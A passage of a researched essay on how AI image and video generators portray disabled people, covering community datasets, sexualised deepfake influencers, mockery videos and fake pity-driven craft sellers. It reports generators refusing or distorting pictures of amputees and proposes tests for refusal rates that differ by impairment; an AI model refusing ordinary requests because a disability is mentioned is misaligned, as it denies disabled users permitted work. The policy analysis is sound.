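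The scorers are not validated for the worst pictures. To protect the leads from distress, disability experts on the research side first screened out sexual or violent images, malformed bodies, pictures that completely erased the disability, and demeaning associations, such as a person with dwarfism drawn as an elf. They sometimes let through one of the less extreme failures when ten attempts had produced nothing better. Because of this screening, the scorers had few examples of the most harmful pictures and might rate one highly. It also meant that outsiders rather than the communities decided what was plainly offensive.

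As with CLIPScore, a service that always chose the highest-scoring picture would lose variety. Blind Kenyans might nearly always appear at a braille device in a mixed classroom, which would misrepresent a community that includes farmers and shopkeepers. A service could reduce this risk by using the scorer to reject bad pictures and then choosing at random among the rest.

### Leaving the choice to the user

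Disabled people could instead make these decisions individually, by writing their own prompts and judging the results. For *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations*, Bennett, Kane and Harrington (2025) recruited 21 people with various disabilities, health conditions and accessibility needs. The participants wrote and edited prompts in their own words on topics they chose, as they would in everyday use. This revealed harms involving race and class as well as disability, which a list of prompts written by researchers could easily miss.

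Rewording the prompts did little to improve how the generators depicted disability, so companies can't make disabled people responsible for good pictures by telling them to write better prompts. An interviewee in the study by Mack and colleagues also had to reword his prompt, because "a person with one arm" kept producing people with an arm in a cast or sling. He switched to "a person with a prosthetic arm" to get a limb difference, but that picture would be wrong for someone who doesn't use a prosthesis.

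Many people who generate pictures of disability aren't disabled and don't know what disabled people object to. Mack and colleagues tested whether these users could learn this from a service. They reduced 17 stereotypes that disabled people had identified in the 2024 focus groups to four kinds: pictures that invite pity, pictures that make people look superhuman or extreme, medical or deathly scenes, and wrongly drawn assistive devices. They selected 50 pictures made with DALL·E 3, ten for each kind and ten without stereotypes.

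Each of the 103 participants rated ten of these pictures, then saw the one-page guide, automatic feedback on each picture, both, or neither, and rated the same pictures again. The guide made participants less willing to use stereotyped pictures. Those who saw it had about 85% higher odds of giving a lower rating the second time than those who didn't. But the guide did not significantly change their opinion of how well the pictures represented disabled people. It also made them less confident in their judgement, perhaps because they now knew how complicated the subject was.

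The automatic feedback, which made no measurable difference overall, came from the language model GPT-4o mini and was often wrong. The model found no stereotype in 17 of the 40 stereotyped pictures and reported a stereotype in 2 of the 10 pictures without one. When the feedback was wrong, participants changed their ratings to match it more than half the time. Missing a stereotype can therefore be worse than giving no feedback, because the user takes the lack of a warning as approval. One disabled participant raised a stereotyped picture's rating for representation because the model had found no stereotype in it.

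Disabled people disagree about which depictions are good, so even a perfect checker would have to favor some of their views over others. One picture showed a person with dyslexia staring at a book while letters swirled around them. One disabled participant praised it for conveying the chaos of trying to read, and another complained that it reduced dyslexia to jumping letters. The researchers had classified a picture of a tired woman at a post office as inviting pity, but a participant with chronic fatigue liked it because some days she found such errands impossible.

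Disabled participants tended to rate stereotyped pictures lower than non-disabled participants did, though the study was too small to test the difference. The guide's general advice therefore seems to be what most disabled people would want, but it can't settle individual cases.

This makes a short guide more suitable than a ban. A service could explain that many blind people dislike blindfolds in pictures, offer an alternative, and still let the user decide. It could also say who made the objection, so that a disabled user who disagrees doesn't feel that a machine is correcting her about her own life.

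### A manufacturer's library of amputees

The prosthesis maker Ottobock has since applied the Community Library method to limb differences in its "Dear AI" campaign, which uses Microsoft's software. According to Ottobock's *Human reality, not cyborg clichés* (2026), more than 60 people from around the world contributed to two datasets totalling about 800 images, one for arms and one for legs. Ottobock's *We're showing AI what it's been missing* says the contributors chose the themes, explained why each picture mattered and decided what to leave out. The datasets are free, but users must register and accept terms set by the company and the community.

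The Austrian Paralympic swimmer Andreas Onea, who lost his left arm in a car crash as a child, leads the group for arms. When he tried to make a picture of himself as an action figure, the generators drew him with two arms, half an arm or a shapeless stump, and sometimes refused. "I'm being digitally disabled," he says in *Dear AI, here's how to portray amputees correctly*, a feature by Zerfass (2026) on Microsoft's website. His complaint fits the social model of disability, since his body had not changed and the software excluded him.

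In the same feature, Ottobock's Martin Böhm says that affected people, not the two companies, make the decisions about representation. But Ottobock started the project, drew on its own network of ambassadors, and sells the devices that many of the pictures show, although the contributors may well have decided freely what individual pictures would show. The feature also promotes Onea's new Ottobock hand and the Microsoft cloud service behind its app. Both companies benefit from the publicity, though this doesn't make the photos less accurate.

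The commercial interest matters most for people who don't use a prosthesis. Generators already tend to give them one, as Jessica Smith found when she asked for pictures of herself. If most of the photos in the datasets show prostheses, training on them could make this happen more often, even though every photo is genuine. Anyone can check the mix by counting how many photos show a limb difference without a device. An organisation of amputees with no products to sell could also review the selection and add what is missing.

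The campaign's own pictures show amputees on Mount Everest, in elite sport and on the red carpet, which is closer to the wondrous style that Garland-Thomson described than to the everyday scenes in the datasets. Advertising needs to attract attention, and these athletes chose to take part. But the datasets' pictures of people cooking and looking after children are more useful for training a generator, because users will want ordinary scenes far more often than mountaineering.

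The datasets also haven't yet been shown to make generators better. Anja Thieme, who oversees the project at Microsoft, says models can learn from much less data if the quality is high. The Community Scorers are evidence of this for judging pictures, but drawing them is a different task. A developer could fine-tune an open generator on the two datasets, then ask people with limb differences to compare its pictures with the original version's without knowing which is which. The test should include requests for people without prostheses, since a generator that improved only at drawing prosthetic limbs wouldn't help Smith.

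## Sexualised images of disabled people

The amputees in Ottobock's datasets chose how to appear. Since spring 2025, other people have been selling sexual pictures of disabled women. Most of these women are invented, and the real ones did not choose how they were shown.

### From Down syndrome to conjoined twins

*People Are Using AI to Create Influencers With Down Syndrome*, a report by the technology news site 404 Media, describes a network of Instagram accounts whose operators stole videos that women had posted online. They used AI to give the women the facial features of Down syndrome, then directed viewers to adult sites to buy nude images. Some of these accounts had over 148,000 followers, according to KnowTechie. Operators had been putting generated faces on stolen videos for some time before they adopted the Down syndrome theme, and a few sold courses on how to do it.

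By the end of May, the videos had spread on TikTok. *The disturbing TikTok trend sexualising fake Down syndrome faces using AI filters* (Fabiani, 2025) described suggestive dances in revealing outfits. CBS News' *Why people are using AI to fake disabilities like Down syndrome online* counted more than 30 accounts on Instagram, YouTube and TikTok that impersonated people with Down syndrome. Only a few disclosed that they used AI. The owner of one, which had more than 130,000 followers and advertised content on an adults-only site, told CBS, "Yeah, I make good money from it." Another account, with over 100,000 followers, said it was collecting donations for the National Down Syndrome Society, an American advocacy group that had never asked for its help.

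404 Media's *Two Heads, Three Boobs* reports on an Instagram account for "Valeria and Camelia", supposedly 25-year-old conjoined twins from Florida, which gained more than 260,000 followers in six weeks. The account did not disclose that the twins were AI-generated. It linked to a paid Telegram channel, where 225 subscribers had each spent at least $11.79 to join, about $2,650 in total. The channel had fewer than one subscriber per thousand Instagram followers, so nearly everyone who encountered the twins saw only the free bikini pictures and the invented stories about dating and being stared at. Any effect on public attitudes would therefore come mainly from those.

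404 Media also found AI-generated influencers with dwarfism, vitiligo (a condition that causes pale patches on the skin) and amputated limbs, as well as several image models built to depict amputees. It attributes the trend to competition among operators, who needed more unusual bodies to attract attention once ordinary generated influencers had filled the market.

Some commercial tools make it easy to create sexualised images of disabled people. Higgsfield, a platform for creating virtual models, offers burns, scars, albinism and vitiligo as options, according to *AI used to make 'fetishised' images of disabled women*, an AFP story published by eNCA in March 2026. Someone with vitiligo would need the same option to make an accurate picture of herself. But Higgsfield promotes it in a video by saying that "AI influencers with vitiligo have been really popular lately".

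### Complaints and removals

Disability organisations condemned the accounts in the AFP story. Britain's Down's Syndrome Association called the altered videos "a scam". The Vitiligo Society objected to fictional people passing as members of its community. Kamran Mallick, who runs Disability Rights UK, compared the images to freak shows. The new accounts are worse than freak shows in one respect, because disabled performers earn nothing from invented ones. Otis Jordan earned his living in a sideshow and wanted to keep the job.

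When CBS asked Meta, TikTok and YouTube about the accounts it had found, each company decided they broke its rules and removed or banned them. Many similar accounts stayed up. Meta opened an inquiry into such sexualised accounts in February 2026. By June, a complaint from Down Syndrome International had led Meta to remove many sexualised deepfakes, according to AFP's *AI-generated videos use Down syndrome to make sales* (2026). It is unclear whether the inquiry contributed to the removals. Nathan Rowe, a programme director at the charity, wanted platforms to act before anyone complained. By June, other accounts were using generated people with Down syndrome to sell crafts by appealing to buyers' pity.

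### Wrongs that can occur separately

The accounts combine several possible wrongs, and a rule against one of them won't necessarily stop the rest.

The harm done by stealing a creator's work is unrelated to disability. Fortune (2024) reports that someone put a different face on pictures of Ashley Suarez, a model with nearly 500,000 followers, reposted them, and earned money from gifts and pornography. Suarez's followers noticed because they recognised her parents' home in the background. She would have lost just as much if the new face had shown Down syndrome.

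Making a sexual image of a real person without her consent is a more serious wrong. The altered videos still show a real woman's body, even if nobody can identify her, and operators use it to advertise pornography. Disabled people's own faces may be involved too. Michelle Sagan of the National Down Syndrome Society told CBS that she had seen friends' faces in AI posts more than once, although she didn't specify that those posts were sexual. For non-consensual intimate images in general, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated such images of them.

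*Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (2024) treats both the creation and the distribution of such images as harmful. If that is right, a generator contributes to the harm by producing one, even if the user never posts it.

Platforms can mistakenly treat this wrong as a question of who should see adult content. *Non-Public Figures Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes*, by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes a case in which a user reported a sexualised video, saying it impersonated a friend without her consent. Meta's experts initially decided to leave the video up and show it only to adults. An age limit keeps children from seeing the video but doesn't help the friend.

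Impersonation deceives followers, who may give money or sympathy to someone who doesn't exist. It may also take attention away from disabled people who post about their own lives. Alex Bolden, who has Down syndrome and works for the National Down Syndrome Society, spent years gaining 24,000 followers on Instagram. Some impostors reached that number in months, though this doesn't prove that Bolden lost any followers to them. One creator told 404 Media that her monthly views had fallen from between one and five million to less than a million. She partly blamed generated influencers, but said changes to Instagram's algorithm might also have contributed.

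Fetishisation is sexual depiction that reduces a person to an impairment. A disabled person can be depicted as sexual without being fetishised. A lingerie portrait of a woman with a prosthetic leg can show her face, taste and confidence, while a close-up of her residual limb for strangers' arousal may show nothing else about her. The distinction is harder to draw in a text prompt. Raquel, an amputee interviewed for *Desiring Disability?* (García-Santesmases, Sanmiquel-Molinero and Ruiz Terol, 2025), described a man who approached her on Facebook after seeing only her picture. She was a woman, an amputee, a wheelchair user and plump, and he told her that she met all his requirements. Any prompt for an invented person is also a list of requirements, so a generator can't recognise fetishisation merely because the user lists an impairment.

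Finally, the pictures may affect disabled people who don't appear in them by spreading false beliefs, encouraging strangers to approach disabled women sexually, or making a condition seem like a costume. AFP describes a generated woman with albinism driving without glasses, although many people with the condition have poor eyesight. Another generated woman has vitiligo that divides her body into a white half and a brown half. Mio, a British influencer with albinism, complained that generated pictures spread the myth that people with albinism have red eyes.

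### If the woman is invented, adult and labelled

The table compares three kinds of sexualised picture.

| Possible wrong | Stolen video with an altered face | Invented woman presented as real | Invented adult, labelled as generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of a creator's work | Yes | No particular video stolen | No particular video stolen |
| Sexual image of a real person without consent | Yes | No, unless she resembles someone | No, unless she resembles someone |
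| Impersonation of a disabled person | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reduction to an impairment | Depends on the picture | Depends on the picture | Depends on the picture |
| Effects on disabled people generally | Likely | Likely | Possible |

A label keeps viewers from thinking the woman is real, but it doesn't correct errors about her condition. Someone who knows that a woman with albinism is invented may still believe that people with albinism have red eyes.

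An invented woman can't feel insulted, as Raquel could, when a man wants her only for her body's features. If a fictional picture wrongs anyone by reducing its subject to an impairment, it must do so through its effects on real disabled people. Pictures of invented amputees might lead men to treat real ones as objects, or they might reduce the demand for photographs that men take of real amputees without asking. Without evidence on which happens more, the case against labelled pictures of fictional adults is much weaker than the case against the stolen videos.

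Kandi Pickard, the president of the National Down Syndrome Society, told CBS that only people with Down syndrome should speak about what it's like to have it. On this view, a non-disabled operator who invents a life story for a character is speaking in someone else's place, even if the character is labelled.

Kami, a virtual influencer, shows how an invented person could meet Pickard's standard. Kinross reports in *Meet Kami, 'a virtual girl with an extra chromosome'* that Down Syndrome International and an advertising agency created Kami with 100 young women with Down syndrome from 16 countries. The women decide what she wears, where she goes and what she likes, and followers are told on her account that she isn't real. If Pickard's principle applied to all fiction, though, it would stop a novelist without Down syndrome from narrating a story as a character who has it. The principle makes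 more sense as a rule for accounts that offer testimony than for every generated picture.

Labels are unreliable in practice. An image generator can attach one to a file, but it can't make the user keep it. 404 Media found an influencer with three breasts and more than 844,000 Instagram followers. Her operator disclosed the use of AI on the site that sold her adult content but not in her Instagram biography, despite Instagram's rules, so her far larger free audience wasn't told.

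### Kafer on devotees

Researchers call people who are sexually attracted to impairments "devotees". Most people who identify as devotees are non-disabled heterosexual men, and amputation attracts them more than any other impairment. The disability scholar Alison Kafer, an amputee, wrote about devotees in a 2012 essay that García-Santesmases and colleagues discuss at length.

Kafer finds devotees disturbing, with reason. Disabled women have reported that devotees stalked them and photographed or filmed them without permission. Many female amputees, including Kafer, avoid joining organisations, sharing pictures or showing their prostheses in public for fear of harassment. Kafer stopped answering messages from women who said they were amputees, in case they were devotees. But she reports that some women who had been deeply ashamed of their bodies became much more confident after discovering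 devotees.

Kafer mainly criticises the assumption, shared by devotees and many of their critics, that anyone who desires a disabled person must do so either in spite of the impairment or because of it. If that were true, a man who loved an amputee would either be a devotee or love her only in part. Kafer wants room for a sexuality that exists "in relationship to" impairment, where the impairment is neither the whole attraction nor something to overlook.

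García-Santesmases and colleagues interviewed six heterosexual amputees in Spain, four women and two men. The experiences of one of the women, Irene, support Kafer's view. Strangers had asked her for photos of her stump, which disgusted her as much as if they had asked for a picture of her breasts. But she was also hurt when sexual partners avoided touching it, because it felt like a rejection of part of her. A generator could repeat either mistake, by making the stump the only subject of an erotic picture or by hiding it whenever the prompt asks for someone attractive.

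Some disabled people want their impairment to be the attraction, at least for a time. Duncan and Goggin's *Something in Your Belly* discusses a 1998 Australian documentary in which Kath Duncan, who was born with two limb differences, explored amputee fetishism. She said she wanted to know what it was like "to be desired because of my impairments". A rule that treated every such wish as degrading would override hers.

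The interviewed amputees generally found devotees strange but acceptable as long as everyone consented. García-Santesmases and colleagues think this ends the discussion too soon. Following the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, they argue that people can consent to a practice that still does systematic damage, so consent doesn't settle whether a desire reflects prejudice. They support changing things like the design of dating sites and cities so that disabled people have more chances to meet partners, but they don't conclude that anyone should punish the desire.

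Their study can't show what most amputees think. All six participants came through contacts at one shop for orthopaedic aids, and neither of the men had heard of devotees before the interview. García-Santesmases and colleagues also note that the literature they reviewed doesn't describe devotees of people with intellectual impairments. Kafer's argument therefore doesn't automatically apply to the Down syndrome accounts, whose owners may be seeking clicks more than serving an established desire.

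### The opposite complaint

Disabled people have complained for decades that others treat them as sexless or as children. García-Santesmases and colleagues cite many studies from the past thirty years that document disabled people's exclusion from romantic and sexual relationships. Scarleteen, a sex education site, links this attitude to the sterilisation of disabled people, which some defended as a way to prevent pregnancy after sexual assault. Down syndrome became a leading example because it can affect a person's capacity to consent. But Scarleteen points out that adults who treat people with Down syndrome as children often deny them sex education, which leaves them less able to make decisions about sex.

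The disability theorist Tobin Siebers argued that disabled people need a "sexual culture". His essay appears with Kafer's in the collection *Sex and Disability*. Siebers objected to the usual idea of a "sex life" because it assumes a private place and a body that can do certain things unaided. Someone in a care home may have no door to lock and may need staff to help her undress. A sexual culture would make sex part of the public access that disabled people demand, along with ramps and lifts. *Sex, Identity, Aesthetics*, a 2021 book about his work, develops this idea and argues that disabled people pursue sexual access in ways that defy conventional propriety.

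Siebers's argument is more about people's lives than pictures of them, but pictures are part of any sexual culture. If generators draw non-disabled adults as attractive but refuse to do so for disabled adults, they reinforce the old idea that disabled people are not attractive. Parra Gómez's Instagram study included a disabled woman who chose to pose in lingerie. If a generator would make a similar portrait for her non-disabled friend, it would have no good reason to refuse her one.

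### The same rules for disabled adults

The obvious remedy is to apply the same sexual-content rules to disabled adults as to other adults. A service that allows images of women in swimwear would then allow them for women who use wheelchairs, and a ban on nudity would apply to everyone. A developer can test this with pairs of prompts that differ only in the impairment, such as "a woman in a red bikini on a beach" with and without "whose left leg ends below the knee". If the service refuses 5% of the prompts that don't mention an impairment and 40% of those that do, the impairment is causing refusals.

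One objection is that disabled women need more protection. AFP cites figures from Britain's Office for National Statistics showing that disabled women are nearly twice as likely as other women to be sexually assaulted. *AI and the Exploitation of Vulnerable Women*, an article from the Catholic media organisation Word on Fire, argues that protecting women at greater risk should come before worries about infantilising them. The risk is real, but the statistic doesn't show that pictures of invented women increase it. A ban on all sexual pictures of disabled adults would also stop disabled women from making sexual pictures of themselves, and it might not make them any safer.

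The objection is stronger for real people whose capacity to consent is in doubt. A generator can't assess that capacity from a photograph, and a diagnosis of Down syndrome doesn't determine it. The safest rule that treats everyone equally is to refuse sexual edits of any real person's photo unless the service can establish that person's consent. This rule protects both Ashley Suarez and a woman with Down syndrome, without presuming that a woman with Down syndrome can't have a sexuality.

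Equal treatment alone misses some of the worst cases. AFP mentions a TikTok video, viewed 4 million times, of a young woman dancing in shorts and a cropped top, with her face altered to show Down syndrome. Her clothes would break few sexual-content rules, and a request to change her face might not mention sex. To stop such a video, a service would need rules against stealing someone's video and impersonating a disabled person, and it would have to apply them using whatever evidence the upload and the conversation provide.

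Some fetish material doesn't look sexual. García-Santesmases and colleagues cite research on pornography whose viewers want to watch disabled women struggle with everyday tasks. A picture of a woman on crutches at the bottom of a staircase could appeal to those viewers or illustrate a campaign for a lift. Refusing all such pictures would also block the campaign's request, so a service should act on any purpose the user states and otherwise draw the picture.

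When the person depicted is an invented adult, equal treatment also means applying the same rules to an erotic focus on a stump as to an erotic focus on other body parts. A service that allows erotic close-ups of feet but rejects those of stumps as degrading treats the impairment itself as obscene. If a service wants to avoid reducing women to body parts, it can refuse both.

The rule covers adults only. Generators should refuse every sexual image of a minor, disabled or not, whether the child is real or invented. According to 404 Media, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok, the chatbot and image generator from Elon Musk's company xAI, made about three million sexualised images around the New Year of 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

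This limit is hard to apply to adults with dwarfism because generators sometimes give them childlike faces and bodies. If a user asks for a 30-year-old woman with dwarfism in lingerie and the model draws someone who looks ten, the service must discard the picture, whatever age the prompt gives. But a check that treats short stature as proof of childhood would also reject accurate pictures of adults. Developers should test their age checks on ordinary, clothed photographs of adults with dwarfism and report how often the checks misclassify them as children. Until the error rate is low, the service should refuse in doubtful cases, because wrongly refusing a picture of an adult does less harm than producing a sexual image of a child.

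## Mockery, and pity used to sell

Classmates who edit a boy into a wheelchair as a joke for their group chat are exploiting him for amusement, even if the image isn't sexual and no one makes money from it.

### Jokes about disability

An image mocks disability when it presents an impairment, or a person because of an impairment, as ridiculous. The target needn't be disabled. *Why Content Moderation Must Account for Disability* (Neogi, 2025) describes an altered picture of the Bollywood star Shah Rukh Khan that makes fun of a stutter he performed in a film. Platforms treated the meme as bullying of the actor, and news reports treated it as a bizarre joke. Neogi points out that hardly anyone discussed what it implied about people who stutter.

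The definition excludes jokes that a disabled person takes part in, and jokes that mock a disabled person for something other than their disability. Suppose a comedian with cerebral palsy asks for a poster of himself spilling a tray of drinks over a heckler. The poster isn't mockery, because he is making the joke and the heckler is its target. An identical poster would be mockery if the heckler made it from the comedian's photo to ridicule his movements.

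The Supreme Court of India (2024) made a similar distinction in a case about stereotypes in a film, contrasting "disability humour", which challenges conventional ideas about disability, with "disabling humour", which demeans disabled people. The court noted that disabled comics often use stereotypes to dispel them, so a stereotype alone doesn't make a joke abhorrent. The context, intention and overall message also matter. The court refused to order cuts, partly because the film board had approved the film and it carried a disclaimer. According to Verfassungsblog's *Lights, Camera, Inclusion?* (2024), the court's position on humour is not binding.

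The judgment also quotes questions for evaluating jokes about disability. One is whether you would be comfortable sharing the joke in front of someone with the disability. That might stop a person who would feel ashamed, but not the classmates, who may want the boy to see the picture. Another question, whether people are laughing "at or with" someone, suits their case better.

Satire of a politician is a test case for the other exclusion, mockery. If a governor who uses a wheelchair has broken a promise about taxes, a cartoon of her rolling over a pile of her own campaign leaflets mocks the broken promise. But a cartoon of her stuck at the bottom of the steps to her office, as proof that she is unfit to govern, mocks her impairment.

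Whether such a cartoon mocks disability depends on what it presents as ridiculous, and sometimes only the caption or that week's news makes that clear. Imagining the governor without her wheelchair is not a reliable test. The leaflet joke would still work without it and the steps joke wouldn't. But if she had cut the budget for ramps, and a cartoonist drew her stranded below a staircase that she had refused to fix, the joke would also need the wheelchair, yet it would ridicule her decision.

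The Indian court warned that satire aimed at marginalised people can "confirm and strengthen people's prejudices". A governor is powerful, so she is a fair target for satire. But a cartoon that treats her wheelchair as proof that she is unfit for office also insults every other wheelchair user who might want her job.

### Stephen Hawking in the wrestling ring

OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. Within a week, users were posting videos of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had motor neurone disease, used a wheelchair and died in 2018. *People Are Making Sora 2 Videos of Stephen Hawking Being Horribly Brutalized*, Christian's 2025 report for the technology site Futurism, describes several. In one, a forklift delivers Hawking to a wrestling ring, where wrestlers knock him to the ground and an announcer shouts, "This shouldn't even be legal!" In others, a cage fighter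 punches him until he falls out of his wheelchair, a bull tramples him, and a crocodile drags him into a river.

Hawking's fame doesn't explain the fight videos well, even though Sora's users also made Michael Jackson rap and John F. Kennedy ramble about Black Friday. The announcer's line shows that the joke is a man who can't defend himself facing people who fight for a living. Little of the joke would be left if the victim were a physicist who could run away. Neogi also treats the videos as ableism, meaning prejudice against disabled people.

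In another, more ambiguous clip, Hawking drops into a skateboarding halfpipe and crashes, with smoke pouring from his wheelchair. People often laugh at skateboarders' crashes, and a version in which he landed the jump could have been admiring. On its own, the clip might be ordinary slapstick, but it looks more like mockery alongside a series in which he is always the victim.

OpenAI told Axios that there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures (*OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage*, 2025). The estates of "recently deceased" public figures could ask it to exclude those figures' likenesses, but OpenAI didn't explain what "recently" meant. Later that month, it paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his daughter Bernice King complained (Fortune, 2025). Such a rule lets an estate protect one dead person's likeness, but it gives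 living wheelchair users no right to object to the Hawking videos, which insult them too.

Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). But AARP's *AI Slop Is Dangerous. Here's How to Detect It* lists several other tools that make realistic clips, including Google's Veo 3.

### A real photograph, and what generators add

People often mock disability without using an image generator. Lizzie Velásquez, an American motivational speaker, has a very rare genetic condition that makes her look prematurely aged because her body lacks fat. In September 2026, someone on X used a photo of her to mock trans women. According to Comic Sands' *Anti-Bullying Activist With Rare Genetic Condition Speaks Out* (2026), the post had more than 1.6 million views when she protested, writing, "My differences are not a punchline." The post mocked disabled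 people as well as trans women, because the insult only works if viewers find Velásquez's face ridiculous.

This had happened to her before. Time's *Activist Called 'World's Ugliest Woman' Responds to Cruel Body Shaming Meme* describes how she objected in 2016 to a meme made from her photo. The Mighty (2020) reported that TikTok users put her photo in a prank that year, and that she told her followers she had seen the same prank done with babies who have Down syndrome.

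Using an invented face might not have spared Velásquez. Researchers knew of fewer than ten cases of her condition when they formally named it in 2016, so many viewers would probably mistake a generated woman with the same features for her.

Generators make it easier to produce mockery in large amounts. The clearest examples concern fat people, who aren't necessarily disabled. In *Sora Is Being Used to Brutally Mock Fat People*, Wilkins found a clip of a woman bungee jumping that had almost 900,000 likes on Instagram, and one of a delivery driver falling through a porch that had over 350,000. Unlike a meme about Velásquez, which requires a photo of her, clips like these require only a sentence and a few minutes. But Wilkins didn't count the clips, and likes measure the size of an audience, so the evidence that there are many such clips is anecdotal.

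Realistic clips can also deceive viewers. Some viewers of the porch clip earnestly discussed whether the driver or the homeowner was at fault. AARP cites a study of nearly 3,200 older adults, who could identify generated content "only moderately better than a coin flip". This matters when a clip shows something that could have happened, but hardly matters for the Hawking videos, since nobody will believe that he fought a crocodile.

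A video that spread in October 2025 appeared to show Zhang Haidi, a Chinese writer and disability advocate, standing up from her wheelchair at an event. Zhang has been paralyzed from the waist down since she was five. Annie Lab's *Video of Zhang Haidi standing from a wheelchair is AI-generated* (2026) traced one frame to a 2012 news photo in which she is seated. The clip contains no insult, but anyone who believed it could conclude that she had been faking her paralysis for most of her life.

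Zhang is famous, so fact-checkers investigated the video and had an old news photo to compare it with. A private person could face the same accusation without that help. Someone who wants to discredit a neighbour needs only an editing tool and a photo from the neighbour's profile, and the neighbour might then have to prove to her employer or a benefits office that she can't stand. Journalists are much less likely to hear about such cases, so published incidents probably understate how often private people are targeted.

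### What harassment does to disabled people

*Vulnerable, Victimized, and Objectified* (Heung, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 disabled people who post publicly on social media and interviewed 20 of them. Of these 50, 96% said they had experienced hate or harassment because of their disability, including some who rarely did. The researchers found participants partly by searching for disability hashtags, and 46 of the 50 posted about disability, so the result may not apply to disabled people who post about other things.

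Mockery is one of the 11 types of harassment in the study. A popular YouTuber and his followers bombarded one man with jokes about his blindness. A stranger joined another participant's gaming stream, brought friends, and made fun of the participant's disability and looks. After being blocked, the stranger came back with a new account, and the participant no longer wanted to stream.

Another type of harassment is accusing someone of faking a disability. One participant was applying for official disability status when a harasser wrote publicly that anyone who could put up a tent at a farmers' market wasn't disabled. A generated video like the one of Zhang could give such a harasser apparent proof.

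Some participants responded by showing less of themselves. One woman refused to post a photo of herself in a wheelchair because she expected negative comments. Mockery can therefore contribute to erasure, because it leaves image generators with fewer photos of disabled people to learn from.

LGBTQ participants reported more harassment. In the researchers' statistical model, they had an 81% chance of experiencing it "often" or "always", compared with 34% for others. The model used data from only 48 people, so these percentages are uncertain. But the post about Velásquez shows how prejudice against disabled people and prejudice against LGBTQ people can combine. One participant also received a comment that treated being queer as a second disability.

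Most of the incidents in the study were comments and messages, not generated pictures. The study is good evidence that ridicule distresses disabled people and drives some of them offline, but it can't show whether a generated picture hurts more than a written insult.

Some people choose to leave hateful posts up. A deaf parent kept one because a reply explaining the prejudice had received 400 likes. *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a study of tools for filtering such hate, notes that some disabled activists use hateful posts as material for educational ones. This is a reason to let people control what appears on their own pages, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to generate more hate.

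The same parent described hateful messages mixed with "a lot of pity". Disabled participants in a study by Kaur, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) received patronising comments when they posted about disability rights, and abuse when they objected. People who seem sympathetic may therefore expect gratitude, and turn on a disabled person who doesn't show it.

### Shopkeepers who don't exist

Sellers can exploit disabled people through pity as well as ridicule. Sentimental pictures have long raised money, and sellers can now generate them without involving a disabled person.

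In June 2026, AFP investigated videos of craftspeople with Down syndrome who asked viewers to support their struggling businesses. The videos advertised resin lamps, crochet handbags and clay bowls. They had millions of views across TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, and many were AI-generated. The operators staged mockery so that viewers would pity the characters and buy the products. According to MEAWW's *Are entrepreneurs with Down syndrome seen in viral videos real?*, the characters said that people bullied them for selling their work, and in some clips strangers at a market insulted them or threw food at them.

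AFP ran the videos through a detection tool, which rated the people as probably AI-generated. Such tools make mistakes, but the backgrounds were better evidence, because different characters appeared in front of identical flags and shelves. The shops were suspicious too. One displayed several five-star reviews with the same filler text. Some of the pottery had first appeared in real potters' videos, and one of the supposedly handmade bags was also sold on Shein, a large online retailer.

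Many of the videos disappeared, but people kept using the method. In July, *No son macetas hechas por un joven con síndrome de Down* (Díaz-Merry, 2026), written for the broadcaster RTVE, exposed a Spanish-language version in which a generated young man with Down syndrome sold "handmade" flowerpots on TikTok.

Nathan Rowe of Down Syndrome International told AFP that the sellers were "preying on people" with a sympathetic but slightly paternalistic view of Down syndrome. He also thought the videos crowded out real entrepreneurs with the condition and could take their business. The videos might even lead viewers to doubt that people with Down syndrome can make such things, and to mistake a real potter's video for a fake.

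Rowe's concerns are plausible, but AFP gives no figures for lost sales. The sellers' profits are also uncertain. Jeremy Carrasco of the AI research firm Riddance took the number of accounts as a sign that the scheme was making money. But the videos cost so little to produce that many accounts could exist even if most earned almost nothing.

The fraud doesn't depend on disability. Carrasco said the same accounts had tried to sell identical products with generated elderly people. Good Morning America reported that ABC News found four nearly identical videos in which different middle-aged men, apparently in the same garage, recited one script about being ridiculed for making lamps. Buyers lose the same money whoever appears in the video, but the version with Down syndrome also harms people who have the condition, by presenting them as objects of pity and competing with those who really do sell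 crafts.

A real potter with Down syndrome could tell the same story about bullying to attract customers without exploiting anyone. A charity could use a clearly labeled, generated picture of a sad child in an appeal without deceiving anyone, but the picture would still encourage the pity that Rowe objects to.

### Why the picture alone looks harmless

A still from one of these videos might show a young man with Down syndrome smiling behind a market stall, holding a clay bowl. It would contain no insult, nudity or violence, and would resemble the scenes of ordinary work that the American dwarfism organisation wanted in its photo library.

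The same is true of some pictures that don't advertise anything. *AI Photos Of Father Ben With Down Syndrome And Son Noah* (Schenk, 2025) examines generated photos that spread on Facebook with a touching story about a young father and his baby. A picture of a disabled man as a parent could be welcome, particularly since harassers called the deaf parent in Heung and colleagues' study "ill-equipped" for the role. But these pictures deceived people because the story presented Ben as real.

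A check that examines only the picture can't separate fraudulent requests from honest ones if both produce the same kind of picture. By Bayes' rule,

P(fraud | flagged) = P(flagged | fraud) · P(fraud) / P(flagged)

If fraudsters' pictures look like honest users' pictures, the check flags the same share of each group, so fraud is as common among flagged pictures as among all requests. Suppose that 2% of requests for a potter with Down syndrome come from fraudsters. Then 98% of the flagged pictures will belong to honest users, such as a café that employs people with Down syndrome. A stricter check would stop more fraudsters, but it would block honest users at the same rate.

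Useful evidence has to come from outside the picture. A user might ask for a script in which the young man claims to have made the bowls himself, upload another potter's footage, or request five different characters in front of the same shelves. A generator with access to the whole conversation could detect these signs. If the user writes the script elsewhere and asks only for the picture, the generator has almost none of this evidence. The social media platform can still see the claim that the man is real, the link to the shop and the copied reviews.

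Disabled people and their families can also be deceived. In December 2025, an AI-generated video in the Philippines told parents of disabled people that they could register online for 100,000 pesos a year. According to VERA Files' *No P100K annual cash aid for PWDs, video AI-GENERATED* (2025), the links led to product listings on shopping sites. A filter for demeaning pictures of disabled people is not designed to catch this kind of deception.

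## What companies' rules forbid and how they are enforced

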